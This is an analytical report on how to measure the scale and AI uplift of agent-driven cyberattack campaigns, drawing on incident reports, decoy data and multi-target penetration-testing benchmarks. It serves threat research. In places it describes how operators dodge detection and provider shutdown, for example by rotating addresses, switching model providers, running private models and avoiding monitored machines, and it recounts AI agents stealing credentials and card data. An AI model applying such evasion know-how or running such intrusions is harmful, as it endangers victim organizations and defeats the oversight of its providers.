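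A larger team can produce more in total while each member produces less. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) doubled the number of agents from 10 to 20 while keeping each session at 20 rounds. Most models completed more tasks overall, but their "pipeline efficiency" fell, from 99.8 to 73.2 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 95.4 to 46.8 percent for OpenAI's o3-mini. The paper suggests that the agents struggled to handle requests and submit finished work in time. Counting only completed tasks would have hidden this drop in efficiency.

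How the agents share the work matters as much as how many there are. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared 260 configurations on six benchmarks, using models from three companies and the same tools, prompts and computing budgets throughout. Some configurations had one agent. The others had several, which worked independently, under a central coordinator, directly with each other, or in a mixture of the two. The paper found three patterns:

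- Coordination brought diminishing returns once a single agent already performed well enough on the task.
- Tasks that relied heavily on tools seemed to carry an extra cost when several agents shared them.
- Errors spread more in systems where no central agent checked the results.

Intrusions rely heavily on tools, so the second pattern is a reason against putting many agents on one victim. The third pattern applies to false findings, such as the invented credentials in the GTG-1002 campaign. If one agent reports a password that doesn't work and nobody checks it, every agent that receives the report may waste time on it.

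Better organization recovers some of the loss. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) studied how token use and each agent's efficiency change as more agents join a web-development project, and concluded that structured coordination can keep the overhead under control.

None of these experiments measured attacks, and their results apply to only part of a campaign. Their agents worked on shared tasks, whereas agents attacking a bank need little or nothing from agents attacking a ministry. The loss of 80 to 100 percent in *Silo-Bench* is therefore more relevant to a system like ARTEX, in which several agents work on the same victim, or to an operator who assigns more agents to a difficult target. It does not predict how 50 agents would perform if they attacked 50 organizations separately.

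Newer models may also coordinate better than Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini, both from 2025. In the Hugging Face case, hundreds of agents joined the attack and exchanged about 58 messages and files each. This shows that a large group of agents can work towards a common goal without anyone organizing them, but it doesn't show how efficient they were, since nobody knows whether 70 of them could have done the same.

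### When one discovery stops every attack

A mistake at a single target can end an entire campaign if all the attacks use the same server, account and tools. A victim who notices the intrusion can share the attackers' network address so that other organizations can block it. The model's provider can close the account, which leaves every agent without a model. Investigators can publish the traces that the tools leave, as CrowdStrike did for Vapor Panda, so that organizations that hadn't noticed an intrusion can check their own systems for those traces.

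Suppose an operator attacks organizations one after another, and each attack has a 1 percent chance of a discovery that ends the campaign. If d is that chance, the expected number of attacks from a list of N, including the one that gives the campaign away, is

[1 − (1 − d)ᴺ] / d.

| Length of the list | Expected attacks before the campaign ends | Expected intrusions at a 10% success rate |
|---|---|---|
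| 100 | 63 | 6.3 |
| 200 | 87 | 8.7 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10.0 |

Ten times as many targets produce only 1.6 times as many intrusions. The simple forecast for the longest list would be 100 intrusions, which is ten times too high.

When agents attack in parallel, most of the attacks may be over before anyone reacts. The number of targets they attack before defenders respond is their throughput multiplied by the defenders' reaction time. At the PaperCut campaign's sustained rate of 14 installations an hour, agents would attack 336 installations if defenders took a day to respond. Even a response within an hour would have been too late for many victims of that campaign, because the agents broke into 78 organizations in the first hour.

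Microsoft counted more than 151,000 failed sign-ins, at up to 2,900 a minute, in one attack by Storm-0940, a Chinese-aligned group that also used ARTEX. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) reports that the group went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. Even at the peak rate, that many failures would take 52 minutes, so the attack was conspicuous for at least that long.

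The risk of a shutdown also links the outcomes at targets that share no software. Suppose the agents share one account, and there is a 50 percent chance that the provider closes it before they achieve anything. If it stays open, each of 30 targets is compromised independently with a probability of 20 percent. The overall success rate is 10 percent, as in the first example, but the shared account alone produces a ρ of 0.11, so the 30 targets provide only as much information as about seven independent ones.

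Attackers can reduce this dependence. Microsoft found that operators using ARTEX vary their network addresses, which makes blocking any one address less effective. iTnews reports that ARTEX, according to its documentation, can connect to models from Anthropic and OpenAI, or to any service with an OpenAI-compatible programming interface. An operator who loses one account can therefore move to another provider. Someone who runs a model on private hardware, as Vapor Panda may have done, has no account for a provider to close.

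ARTEX's developer made the original code unavailable on 8 October after reports of abuse, but this has had little visible effect. Vapor Panda began its campaign nine days later, and copies continued to circulate. By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX consoles exposed on the internet, according to the FBI alert.

An operator can change an address more easily than the agents' behavior. By default, ARTEX does not hide its bursts of requests and rapid retries, which stand out in a victim's logs. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wrote that attack frameworks of this type "trade stealth for speed", and warned that later ones might be built for stealth. By Little's law, slowing the agents down to avoid notice would lower throughput unless the operator kept more targets in progress.

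## What reports of real campaigns can and cannot measure

Investigators have observed AI-assisted campaigns from four places: the AI provider's logs, the attacker's own server, decoy systems, and victims' networks. A report can count only what was visible from its source. An AI provider can see what an attacker asks its model to do, but often not whether the attack worked. Investigators working on one victim's network can't see the hundreds of other targets where the same attacker may have failed.

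### The AI provider's logs

A provider can read the instructions an operator types, the commands the model issues and the results it receives. It can time the model's work and record failures that no victim noticed. The hours and approval points that Anthropic reported for the GTG-1002 campaign came from this kind of evidence.

A provider's logs cover only its own service, and some operators use several services at once. In September 2026, the security company Gambit uncovered a campaign against online shops. The operator used Claude, DeepSeek and GLM models, according to *AI agents stole 600,000 credit card records for $25 a scan* (Constantin, 2026). A provider that saw only its own model's share could mistake a large campaign for a small one. An operator who runs an open model on private hardware leaves no provider logs. The Vanguard USA reports that the FBI found Chinese models to be the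 most common on attackers' copies of ARTEX, so American companies' logs probably miss much of what attackers do with that tool.

### The operator's server

Some operators leave their working files publicly readable on the internet. These files can include the target list, the failed attempts and the operator's instructions, which together cover most of the funnel. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* draws on a large collection of prompt logs that coding tools had left on attackers' machines. In June 2026 the security company Hunt.io found 13 servers in Hong Kong that held victims' source code, attack scripts and operator logs, according to SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026).

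*AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), from Amazon's cloud business AWS, describes one of the largest campaigns of early 2026. A Russian-speaking person or small group broke into more than 600 FortiGate network firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February. AWS counted devices, and the number of organizations is likely lower than 600 because AWS noticed groups of neighboring addresses that probably belonged to one large organization or to a company managing firewalls for its clients.

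An operator's records can also be wrong. Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* describes a campaign against PaperCut servers, whose files the security company recovered. The operator's program recorded a success whenever a certain phrase appeared in its output, but the phrase also appeared in the command that the program had written, so it counted successes before any connection had opened. The operator's side found and fixed the fault, but a researcher who had copied the results a day earlier would have copied the false successes.

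### Decoys

A decoy, or honeypot, imitates a real system but has no legitimate users, so almost any attempt to use it is suspicious. Amazon's decoy network, MadPot, has tens of thousands of sensors and records nearly two billion interactions with attackers a day, according to Computertrends' *Útoky na AI systémy rostou nejrychleji, útočníci nasazují autonomní agenty* (2026).

A decoy normally records only the attack on itself, but in autumn 2026 some of Amazon's decoys also recorded information about the attackers' wider campaigns. These decoys imitated services that provide access to language models. Agents resend much of their history at every step, so those that mistook a decoy for a working model service sent it their plans and results. CJ Moses, who leads security at Amazon, wrote that between 3 October and 5 November the decoys captured requests from ARTEX agents that included "operating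 memory from offensive campaigns". For those requests, Amazon saw roughly what an AI provider would have seen.

The captured records named hundreds of targets, most prominently in a campaign to steal the keys that give software access to paid AI models. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* reports that operators had told the agents to go through countries in a fixed order, to put companies' live systems ahead of personal projects, and to grade each stolen credential by whether it worked and what it gave access to. Amazon warned that the attackers had not necessarily breached every target in the records. It also could not verify every outcome independently, according to Columbus Post's *Amazon Uncovers AI-Powered Cyberattack Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify and Other AI Platforms* (2026). The figure of "hundreds" therefore counts the targets named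 in the records, and the number of breaches is unknown.

Moses gives the period in which the decoys captured requests. Cybernews reported this as a campaign that began on 3 October and that Amazon disrupted on 5 November, while Columbus Post reported that the observations lasted until mid-November. Dividing the number of targets by the 34 days from 3 October to 5 November would give the campaign's throughput only if the campaign began and ended when Amazon's observations did.

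Decoys are better at counting attempts. MadPot recorded about 680,000 attempts to exploit known flaws in AI software in the first quarter of 2026 and 6.2 million in the third. Attempts against all other technologies rose by only 80 percent, according to Clubic's *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS* (2026). The ninefold rise doesn't show that more attackers are using AI, because the count includes attacks on AI software by any means. It also doesn't show that there are more attackers, because one program that keeps retrying can make thousands of attempts.

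One visitor to a decoy looked like an AI agent. It carried out 94 actions in 12.7 minutes, or about 440 an hour, which is eleven times the rate CrowdStrike gave for a person at a keyboard. AWS concluded with moderate confidence that the visitor was autonomous. A person would have needed hours to understand the decoy's unfamiliar tools, and a fixed script could have kept up the pace but could not have used tools its author had never seen. This is good evidence of speed against one target, but the decoy could not record how many other systems the same operator was attacking at the same time.

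Whether an agent encounters a decoy depends on where the decoy is. Tracebit's *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries* reports 59 test runs of ARTEX in a cloud environment that contained decoys, and the agents touched one in every run, usually within five minutes. Tracebit sells decoys, so it has an interest in this result, and 59 runs without a miss are still compatible with agents missing the decoys up to 5 percent of the time. Decoys on the open internet, by contrast, mostly catch attackers who search widely. An operator who picks thirty ministries by name may never touch a decoy if none of those ministries has planted any.

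### Investigations at victims

People with access to a victim's systems can often tell what the attackers took, so they provide the best evidence for the later stages of the funnel. For example, the FBI cited ARTEX attacks on South Korean financial institutions in which attackers took personal information on about 67,000 people.

Even reports of real campaigns have gaps in their evidence. TechRadar's *AntiFox AI agents hijacked by hackers* reports that the security company Arctic Wolf studied break-ins by attackers using AntiFox, a modified version of ARTEX, but could not determine how they had first entered some of the web servers. In another case, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare observed about 400 requests to copy out databases within one hour but didn't confirm whether any succeeded.

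Victims' records also can't be used to calculate an attacker's success rate. If ten companies call in the same investigators, the investigators learn of ten successful attacks but not how many attacks on other companies failed. Reports based on victims can also cover the same incidents. Cybernews notes that the FBI's alert on ARTEX summarizes 11 earlier reports and describes no new incidents, so adding its cases to theirs would count them twice.

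The strongest reports combine evidence from the attackers' files with evidence from the victims' systems. Blackpoint began with an attack on one PaperCut server and followed the traffic back to the operator's files. Gambit checked the files it had recovered against the victims' websites and found the attackers' code still running there.

### Which campaigns come to light

Large campaigns are overrepresented among known campaigns because each additional victim is another chance for the campaign to be noticed. Suppose each victim independently has a 2 percent chance of exposing the campaign. A campaign with 5 victims would then be discovered about 10 percent of the time, and one with 100 victims about 87 percent of the time. If there were 100 of the small campaigns and 10 of the large ones, investigators would find roughly ten small and nine large. The known campaigns would average about 50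 victims each, while the true average would be about 14.

Failed campaigns are less likely to be discovered or described in detail. A campaign that breaches nobody has no victims to report it, so it can come to light only if a provider, decoy or defender detects it, or if the operator makes a mistake. Security companies also have little reason to publish a long account of an attack that achieved nothing. Unit 42's description of an agent that failed in all three attempts is unusual, and Unit 42 also had the operator's manual break-ins to write about.

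Which campaigns can be studied in detail also depends on how careless the operators are. Censys, a company that scans the internet, found 1,465 machines with exposed ARTEX consoles but only 32 open file directories on them. At most about 2 percent of these machines therefore offered the kind of files that Blackpoint and Gambit worked from, and the 1,465 already exclude operators who hid their consoles. The total number of machines running ARTEX is uncertain. Arete's *Threat actor leverages AI to breach FortiGate devices* lists about 4,100 addresses that may host it, nearly three times Censys's figure.

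Operators who leave their files open may also be less skilled than others. AWS rated the FortiGate operator's technical ability as low to medium and the operator's own security as inadequate. More skilled intruders would be harder to find, especially if they avoid monitored machines, as Vapor Panda's operator once instructed. The typical campaign is therefore probably smaller than those in published reports, and the best operators may be more capable than the reports indicate.

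### How one set of numbers changed in retelling

Gambit's case shows what can happen to a count after publication. The company recovered a server belonging to a Chinese-speaking operator who had been attacking online shops since July 2026. The operator's AI agents stole stored card records and planted skimmers, hidden code that copies card details as customers pay.

The wording closest to Gambit's own is in TechRadar's *Massive Chinese hack uses AI agents to steal over 600,000 credit cards* (2026), which quotes the company at length. Between 10 and 15 September, the agents made 105 attack waves and compromised 27 organizations "to varying degrees". Other outlets gave different versions:

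- Ofonagoro (2026), in *AI Agents Used to Steal 600K+ Credit-Card Records*, summarized the case as more than 100 attacks and 27 compromised organizations, leaving the qualification out of the summary.
- CNews' *По приказу на китайском ИИ-агенты похитили 600 тыс. банковских карт* (2026) gives at least 27 hacked companies in one place and at least 27 successful waves out of 105 in another.
- Lebanon24's *هجوم سيبراني ضخم... 600 ألف بطاقة ائتمانية ضحية* reports 105 waves that targeted at least 27 organizations, so the victims have become targets.
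- Таралеж's *Хакер използва AI, за да проникне в десетки организации за пет дни*, which cites Forbes, gives up to 100 organizations attacked and at least 30 websites accessed.

All these figures come from Gambit, and most of them are compatible. Twenty-seven organizations could easily own 30 websites, and a few of the 100 organizations could have faced a second wave. But the reports imply different success rates. If the agents attacked 100 organizations, the rate is 27 percent. TechRadar also reports that they attacked around ten companies a day, which would mean about 50 in five days and a rate of 54 percent. El Balad, a news site that repeats the figures of 100 and 30, adds that the number of successful breaches remains unclear. Таралеж reports that some victims confirmed an attack but none had publicly confirmed its full extent.

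Reports differ more on the number of infected websites. CNews counts at least 119 sites with skimmers over the whole campaign, while TechRadar used "hundreds of sites" in its headline. CNews also reports that the attacker placed skimmers on the sites of five companies. If those five companies own all 119 sites, the "hundreds of sites" in the headline correspond to five intrusions.

Some reports also presented the cost of a scan as the cost of a target. The average in the operator's own records was $25.46 per scan, over 101 completed scans. A scan costs money whether or not it leads to a compromise, so if 27 percent of the scanned companies were compromised, the scanning alone would cost about $94 per compromised company.

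Some of Gambit's less quoted numbers are more useful for measuring parallel work. From 23 to 31 August, the operator ran one tool, the vulnerability scanner Strix, 146 times on 138 hosts, for a total of 633 hours. Those nine days contain 216 hours, so by Little's law about three scans were running at once on average, which is few for a campaign that attacked dozens of companies within a week.

Gambit also counted 1,951 prompts that the operator typed to Hermes, the agent that directed the attacks, over 260 sessions, and reported "only a few prompts per target". If a target took five prompts and each needed two minutes of reading and typing, the operator spent ten minutes on it. This estimate is near the bottom of the range of 8 minutes to 2 hours calculated from Anthropic's account of GTG-1002, but it leaves out any time the operator spent checking results without typing.

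Older figures have changed in the same way when repeated. Carrier Management (2026) repeated Anthropic's figure of 17 organizations in the 2025 extortion case without the qualifier "potentially", as The Japan Times had done earlier.

### The campaigns side by side

In this table, "confirmed" means that investigators reported evidence of access. In most rows, only those investigators have seen the evidence.

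| Campaign | Unit | Targeted | Confirmed | Period | Vantage point | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion with Claude Code, 2025 | organizations | unknown | unknown (at least 17 "potentially" affected) | one month | provider's logs | directed the work throughout |
| GTG-1002, 2025 | organizations | about 30 | "a handful" | unknown (detected in September) | provider's logs | chose targets, approved key steps |
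| FortiGate, 2026 | devices | unknown | over 600 | 39 days | operator's server | ran attacks with AI-written tools and plans |
| Unit 42's n8n case, 2026 | organizations and servers, mixed | over 460 | 14 | unknown | operator's server | made all 14 break-ins by hand |
| Taiwan's government, 2026 | user accounts | unknown | 85 (Dream's figure) | July | operator's files | disputed |
| PaperCut, 2026 | installations | at least 517 | at least 440 | 31 hours | operator's server | launched and adjusted the campaign |
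| Gambit's online shops, 2026 | organizations | up to 100 | 27, "to varying degrees" | five days | operator's server, victims' websites | typed short instructions |
| Cairn online shops, 2026 | websites targeted, companies breached | over 1,200 | over 100 | three weeks | exposed control panels | set goals |
| Vapor Panda, 2026 | organizations | over 200 | 9 (about 140 with less certain cases) | 11 days | operator's transcripts, victims' systems | stepped in at decision points |
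| Theft of AI keys with ARTEX, 2026 | AI applications | hundreds | unknown | unknown (observed for 34 days) | decoys | set priorities and limits |

The "confirmed" column counts different things in different rows, so it can't be used to rank these campaigns. The FortiGate figure is the largest, but it counts devices that the attacker could enter with a guessed password. The Vapor Panda row counts nine organizations where CrowdStrike saw what the attackers did after breaking in.

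### How much of the scale is due to AI

AI's contribution, often called uplift, is the difference between what an operator achieved and what ordinary scripts would have achieved. A campaign report can include a count of the operator's results, but its writers usually have to guess the baseline for scripts.

Blackpoint's files make the guess easier for PaperCut. Their dates and software match GreyNoise's account, so the two companies probably studied the same campaign. The part that worked at scale was an ordinary program whose settings allowed it to process up to 200 targets at once and return to unfinished ones for up to 100 rounds. It handled the targets in threads, which are parallel lines of work inside one program, so each target didn't need its own AI agent. An "AI-driven" campaign can therefore attack many targets at once using software that contains no AI.

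Blackpoint believes AI supported that program by helping to research the flaws, write and debug the code, and keep notes from which a later session could continue. Blackpoint attributes the notes to an AI assistant partly because some of them refer to tasks "requested by user". It found no evidence that AI had chosen and compromised hundreds of targets without a person.

The notes also list 291 failed targets by cause. On 161 of them, the attack ran to its last step but the expected output never appeared. On 60, the attackers' commands ran but could not create an administrator account. Another 56 rejected a change of settings, 12 timed out, and 2 failed for other reasons. With this breakdown, the operator could fix one problem at a time instead of repeating the same attack everywhere. After one fix let the program detect the type of web connection a server used, it completed its work on eight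 more targets.

The group of 60 matters when counting successes. Running commands on a system is a foothold by the usual definition, but the operator's program recorded these targets as failures because its goal was further access.

Another fault appeared only when the operator attacked many targets at once. Every copy of one tool tried to use the same network port on the attackers' machine, so the method failed until the program gave each copy its own port. A person could also have diagnosed this, so the gain from AI depends on how much longer a person would have taken to solve all such problems.

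Suppose the owners of vulnerable PaperCut installations fixed half of the remaining ones each week. If the operator had needed two extra weeks to build everything by hand, about 110 of the 440 victims would still have been open to attack, and AI would account for the other 330. If the operator had needed only two extra days, about 360 would still have been open to attack, and AI would account for about 80. We can't tell which estimate is closer from Blackpoint's files, because they don't show how fast this operator works without AI.

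The FortiGate case has a stronger baseline. AWS judged that this scale would previously have required "a significantly larger and more skilled team". But the attacker got in by trying commonly reused passwords on login pages open to the internet, without exploiting any flaw in the devices. Ordinary programs have guessed passwords in bulk for many years, so the 600 devices are weak evidence of what AI added.

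AI probably mattered more after the operator first gained access, when the operator used it to write tools for reading stolen settings, to map networks and to plan next steps. In one case the operator gave a model the full layout of a victim's network and asked for a plan to reach further systems. AWS called the campaign broad but shallow. The operator took complete credential databases from some organizations, but attacks that went beyond the simplest automated routes largely failed, and the operator usually moved on to easier victims.

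Uplift can therefore differ for speed, scale and depth, so each needs its own baseline. For PaperCut, the most plausible gain is in speed, since the operator went from an empty workspace to a first foothold in four hours. The gain in scale is harder to separate from the effect of the ordinary program that carried out the attacks. The gain in depth is uncertain because the operator took full control of only 12 organizations and left many others alone.

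Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers matched 13,873 observed actions to techniques in the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue and gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score adds three parts: the attacker's profile, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or potential impact. The researchers added the parts because multiplying them would give zero whenever one was missing, for example when someone had built working malware but had no known victim. The score measures how worrying a case is, and the researchers state that it does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

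The number of techniques an attacker used correlated only weakly with the score (0.27), accounting for about 7 percent of the variation. GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100 with 30 techniques, nearly twice the median of 16, but several low-risk accounts used more. Guru and colleagues attribute the difference in scores to orchestration, meaning that the attackers built software that let Claude chain the stages of an attack and decide what to do next. ATT&CK had no category for orchestration.

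The explanation is plausible but relies heavily on one case. The score also includes Anthropic's own judgment of how much the model contributed, so an attack that Claude largely ran would tend to score highly by design.

The sample limits what the study can show about attackers in general. Its 832 accounts are only some of those Anthropic banned, and the researchers picked them because enough detail was available. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first half of the year to 56 percent in the second, but Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. They also have no record of what the same people could do without Claude, so the score is a rating of AI's role, not a measured difference from a baseline.

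The weak link between technique count and risk is what one would expect if risk also depends on the number of targets. An operator who uses the same 16 techniques has a technique count of 16 whether they attack one company or 300. The study doesn't report how many organizations each account attacked, so it can't show whether the accounts with the highest risk scores also attacked the most targets.

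## Existing tests with more than one target

Several published tests give agents more than one host, service or network to attack. In some, a group of agents attacks a single organization, and in others, one agent moves through the hosts of a single network. To measure a campaign like GTG-1002's or Vapor Panda's, a test would have to run many agent instances against separate organizations at the same time.

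### Several agents in one university network

The most realistic of these tests took place on a live network. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2026) had ten professionals and several AI systems look for weaknesses in a large research university's computer science networks. These networks contain about 8,000 hosts in 12 subnets, or sections, seven of which anyone can reach from the internet. The university's IT staff knew about the test and let through suspicious actions that they would normally have stopped.

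The researchers tested six existing agents and their own system, ARTEMIS. In ARTEMIS, a supervisor assigns tasks to sub-agents, and a separate module tries to reproduce each finding before the system submits it. One version ran entirely on GPT-5. The other used a mixture of 2025 models, including Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, as the supervisor and Claude Sonnet 4 for the sub-agents. Both versions ran for 16 hours, but the researchers scored only the first ten because they had asked the professionals for about ten hours of work.

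Each valid vulnerability earned points for technical difficulty and for severity. The mixed version submitted 11 findings, of which 9 were valid (82 percent). It came second with 95.2 points, behind a professional with 111.4. The GPT-5 version also submitted 11, but only 6 were valid, and it came seventh. The ranking depends on the scoring. Two professionals each had 13 valid findings, but one of them finished below the mixed version.

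Whenever a scan turned up something interesting, ARTEMIS immediately started a sub-agent to investigate it in parallel. It ran up to 8 sub-agents at once and averaged 2.82. The professionals had no equivalent. One of them noted a vulnerable server, which others went on to report, but never returned to it. But ARTEMIS tended to submit a finding and move on, and on one product it reported minor faults but missed a flaw that gave control of Windows machines. Eight of the ten professionals found that flaw.

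The researchers did not vary the number of sub-agents, so the study can't show how much the extra ones helped. Comparing ARTEMIS with Codex, which also ran on GPT-5, doesn't isolate the effect either, since the two systems differ in memory, instructions and checking. The comparison does show how much the time window matters. Codex stopped on its own after less than 20 minutes with 4 valid findings, while the GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS took up to ten hours to produce 6. Codex's findings were mostly the kind an ordinary scanner produces. An operator with one target would probably prefer the longer search, but one with a thousand targets might do better spending 20 minutes on each.

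The professionals' results give a rough measure of how findings grow with the number of testers. Working separately on the same network, the ten professionals made 69 valid findings, an average of 6.9 each, but only 49 of these were different vulnerabilities. The group therefore found about seven times as many vulnerabilities as one person did on average.

The ARTEMIS version that came second cost $59 an hour, about the same as the $60 that the paper's summary gives for a professional. The $18 an hour that the summary gives for "certain ARTEMIS variants" is the cost of the GPT-5 version.

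ARTEMIS measures several agents spread over many hosts, all inside one organization, so even a perfect score would have meant only one victim.

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) compares a single agent, a lead agent that starts helpers with separate contexts, and a lead agent whose helpers share a communication channel. Its later experiments used the last arrangement because it allowed coordinated work across sections of the network. The lead agent decided how many helpers to start, based on its own assessment of the scenario. This makes the effect of group size hard to measure, because if the lead agent starts more helpers on harder networks, large groups will look worse than they are.

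### Many networks, one at a time

In *Incalmo*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) built MHBench, a set of 40 emulated networks with 22 to 50 hosts each. One imitates the network of the credit agency Equifax that was breached in 2017. Their attack system, also called Incalmo, uses a language model to plan in large steps, such as taking over a server, and specialized programs to carry out each step.

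With Claude Sonnet 4 as the planner, Incalmo obtained at least one critical asset (a key host or important data) in 37 of the 40 networks, while the best existing system, using the same model, did so in 3. Incalmo's successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most $15 each.

Each of the 40 attacks in the test was a separate exercise, so the test doesn't show whether attacks run at the same time would slow each other down. If each network is treated as one organization, the simple forecast is that an operator who started all 40 attacks together would have 37 victims within an hour, for no more than $555 plus the cost of the failures. Singer and colleagues measure reliability, the chance that any given run succeeds, separately from success, so the 37 seems to count networks where Incalmo succeeded at least once. A single attempt at each network could produce fewer victims.

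The simple forecast also fails if real networks differ from the emulated ones. Lin and colleagues included Incalmo among their six existing agents, and in the university network it stalled during early reconnaissance and found nothing. They blame its rigid task plan. The comparison isn't exact, because they ran it on GPT-5, which Singer and colleagues had found was kept from carrying out attacks by OpenAI's safeguards. Still, a forecast for real organizations based on the 37 would not have predicted this failure.

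In *AgentCyberRange*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) cover two stages of an intrusion. For the first, they collected 110 vulnerabilities in 15 web applications, including WordPress. For the second, they built eight networks resembling those of companies, with 156 internal hosts in total. Only 43 of those hosts are part of a route the attacker can use. The other 113 are dead ends, like most machines in a real company.

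They tested six combinations of a model and its software, all from 2026, and ran each three times. An agent had up to two hours per task, with 150 steps for a web application and 500 for a network. Automatic checks looked for proof of each success, such as a marker file that the agent had placed on a host. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, running in Codex, did best:

| | Web vulnerabilities | Progress through the networks |
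|---|---|---|
| Average of three runs | 16.1% | 31.7% |
| Found in at least one of three runs | 28.2% | 43.9% |
| Average with detailed hints | 33.0% | 46.3% |

The first two rows show how much targets differ. If each run had a 16.1 percent chance of finding every web vulnerability, three independent runs would find 41 percent of them. The actual figure for three runs was only 28.2 percent, because some vulnerabilities were found repeatedly and others never. The gap is similar for the networks, where three independent runs would have reached 68 percent. An operator who retries failed targets therefore gains less than the average success rate implies.

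Agents also wasted many steps on hosts without a usable weakness. An operator with a long list of organizations faces the same problem on a larger scale. But the test does not measure how well agents choose between organizations, because each trial runs in its own isolated copy of one task. Although the test's software can deploy many trials, which saves the researchers time, the trials are not parts of a single campaign.

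The test also differs from a campaign in how it treats refusals. Claude Opus 4.7 stopped 12 network trials for safety reasons, and Liu and colleagues left these out of its success rate. Excluding them is reasonable for measuring skill, but an attacker whose model refuses has still failed to get in.

*RangeFactory* has by far the most networks, 1,148, because a program generates them. They contain 287 different attack chains, and each chain appears in four networks that differ only in the ordinary machines around it. Every model gets one attempt of up to an hour for each combination of network and hint level. One attempt at each of many targets is closer to how a campaign works than ten attempts at one. But the four versions of a chain have the same weaknesses, so attacks on them tend to succeed or fail together, and the effective number of targets could be nearer 287 than 1,148. As in the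 other two tests, the agent works on only one network at a time.

### Forty web services at once

In *CTFExplorer*, previously called CyberExplorer, the agents work on several targets in the same run. *CTFExplorer* puts 40 vulnerable web services from hacking contests on one virtual machine. A first agent scans the machine and lists the services. The software then starts a fixed number of agent teams, each on its own service, and waits for all of them to finish before starting the next batch.

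This waiting reduces throughput. Suppose ten teams start together, nine finish in 15 minutes and the tenth takes an hour. Nine places stay empty for 45 minutes, so about two thirds of the batch's capacity goes unused. An attacker's software could start the next target as soon as a place became free.

A success is a correct flag. The six models, released in 2025 and 2026, found few of them:

| Model | Correct flags out of 40 | Wrong flags |
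|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 11 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 1 |
| GPT 5.2 | 7 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 5 | 2 |

Each service had its own limit on money and steps. An agent could ask for more, and the software gave up early on services that looked hopeless, but the money saved was not pooled. The test therefore covers only part of the choice an operator faces when dividing a single budget across the whole list.

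In a further experiment, when a team member ran out of budget or made no progress, the software replaced it with a new agent that received its notes. With Claude Opus 4.5 and up to ten such agents per service, at 15 cents each, the software started 296 agents. It used an average of 1.7 agents on each solved service and 9.3 on each unsolved one. These averages imply that the agents solved 10 services and that about 94 percent of all agents went to the 30 unsolved ones.

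Allowing only four agents per service, with $1 each, reduced the total to 119 agents and raised the number of solved services to 15. This doesn't prove that fewer agents are better, because the limit per service also rose from $1.50 to $4. The experiment may also define "solved" more loosely than the main test does. GPT 5.2 is listed as solving 22 to 25 services in the experiment, depending on the settings, but has only 7 correct flags in the main results. Still, the difference between solved services and dead ends is too large to be explained by a looser definition. It also matches the earlier calculation for Cairn, where the length of failed attempts largely determined how many sites were in progress.

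*CTFExplorer* is the closest of these tests to a campaign, because an agent that fails at one service can still attack the other 39. But all 40 services run on one machine, and each has at least one weakness, while most targets on a real attacker's list have no known way in. The services also have no owners who might notice an attack on one and warn the others. The test covers the funnel's step from attempt to foothold on websites.

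### Ten attempts at one network

Some tests repeat the same attack, and in a summary the repeated runs can look like a campaign. *From Controlled to the Wild* uses "campaign" to mean several runs against the same target. Most of its authors work for Ethiack, a company that sells automated penetration testing.

The paper tests three agent systems on three deliberately vulnerable applications, in which security researchers had identified 108 vulnerabilities. Two of the systems ran with each of four models, and every combination ran three times on every application. A language model compared the agents' findings with the list of 108, and a matching procedure counted duplicate reports of the same vulnerability once.

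The researchers scored each run separately and then merged the three runs. Strix, the scanner that the operator in Gambit's case had used, found nearly twice the share of known vulnerabilities when its three runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 were combined, and most of its reports were still accurate. PentAGI, another open-source system, produced so many false reports with the same model that its merged result scored lower than its average single run on a measure that favors accuracy.

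AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the version of Claude Mythos Preview that completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. All ten attempts on each range targeted the same network, so the six successes on The Last Ones would be six break-ins at one victim if the network belonged to a real company. Of the existing results, these are the easiest to mistake for a many-target test.

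At a 60 percent success rate, at least one of three independent attempts would get into that one company 94 percent of the time. A single attempt at each of ten different companies might succeed everywhere, or nowhere if all ten had fixed the weakness that the route through The Last Ones depends on. Repeated attempts on one company show how much the model's choices vary from run to run, but not how much companies vary.

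Even for The Last Ones, ten attempts leave a wide margin, since 6 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 26 to 88 percent. For networks in general the margin is wider still. The results of *AgentCyberRange* allow a rough estimate. Using the beta-binomial model from the earlier section, the gap between its average and its best-of-three results implies a correlation between repeated attempts at the same target of about 0.45 for web vulnerabilities and 0.6 for networks. Applying the formula for the effective number of targets, ten attempts at one network would then carry as much information about networks in general as

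10 / (1 + 9 × 0.6) ≈ 1.6

different networks attacked once each, or about 2 with the lower correlation. These values come from one model and one set of tasks, so they may not fit AISI's ranges exactly. But AISI had only two ranges at the time, and no number of repetitions could have made up for that.

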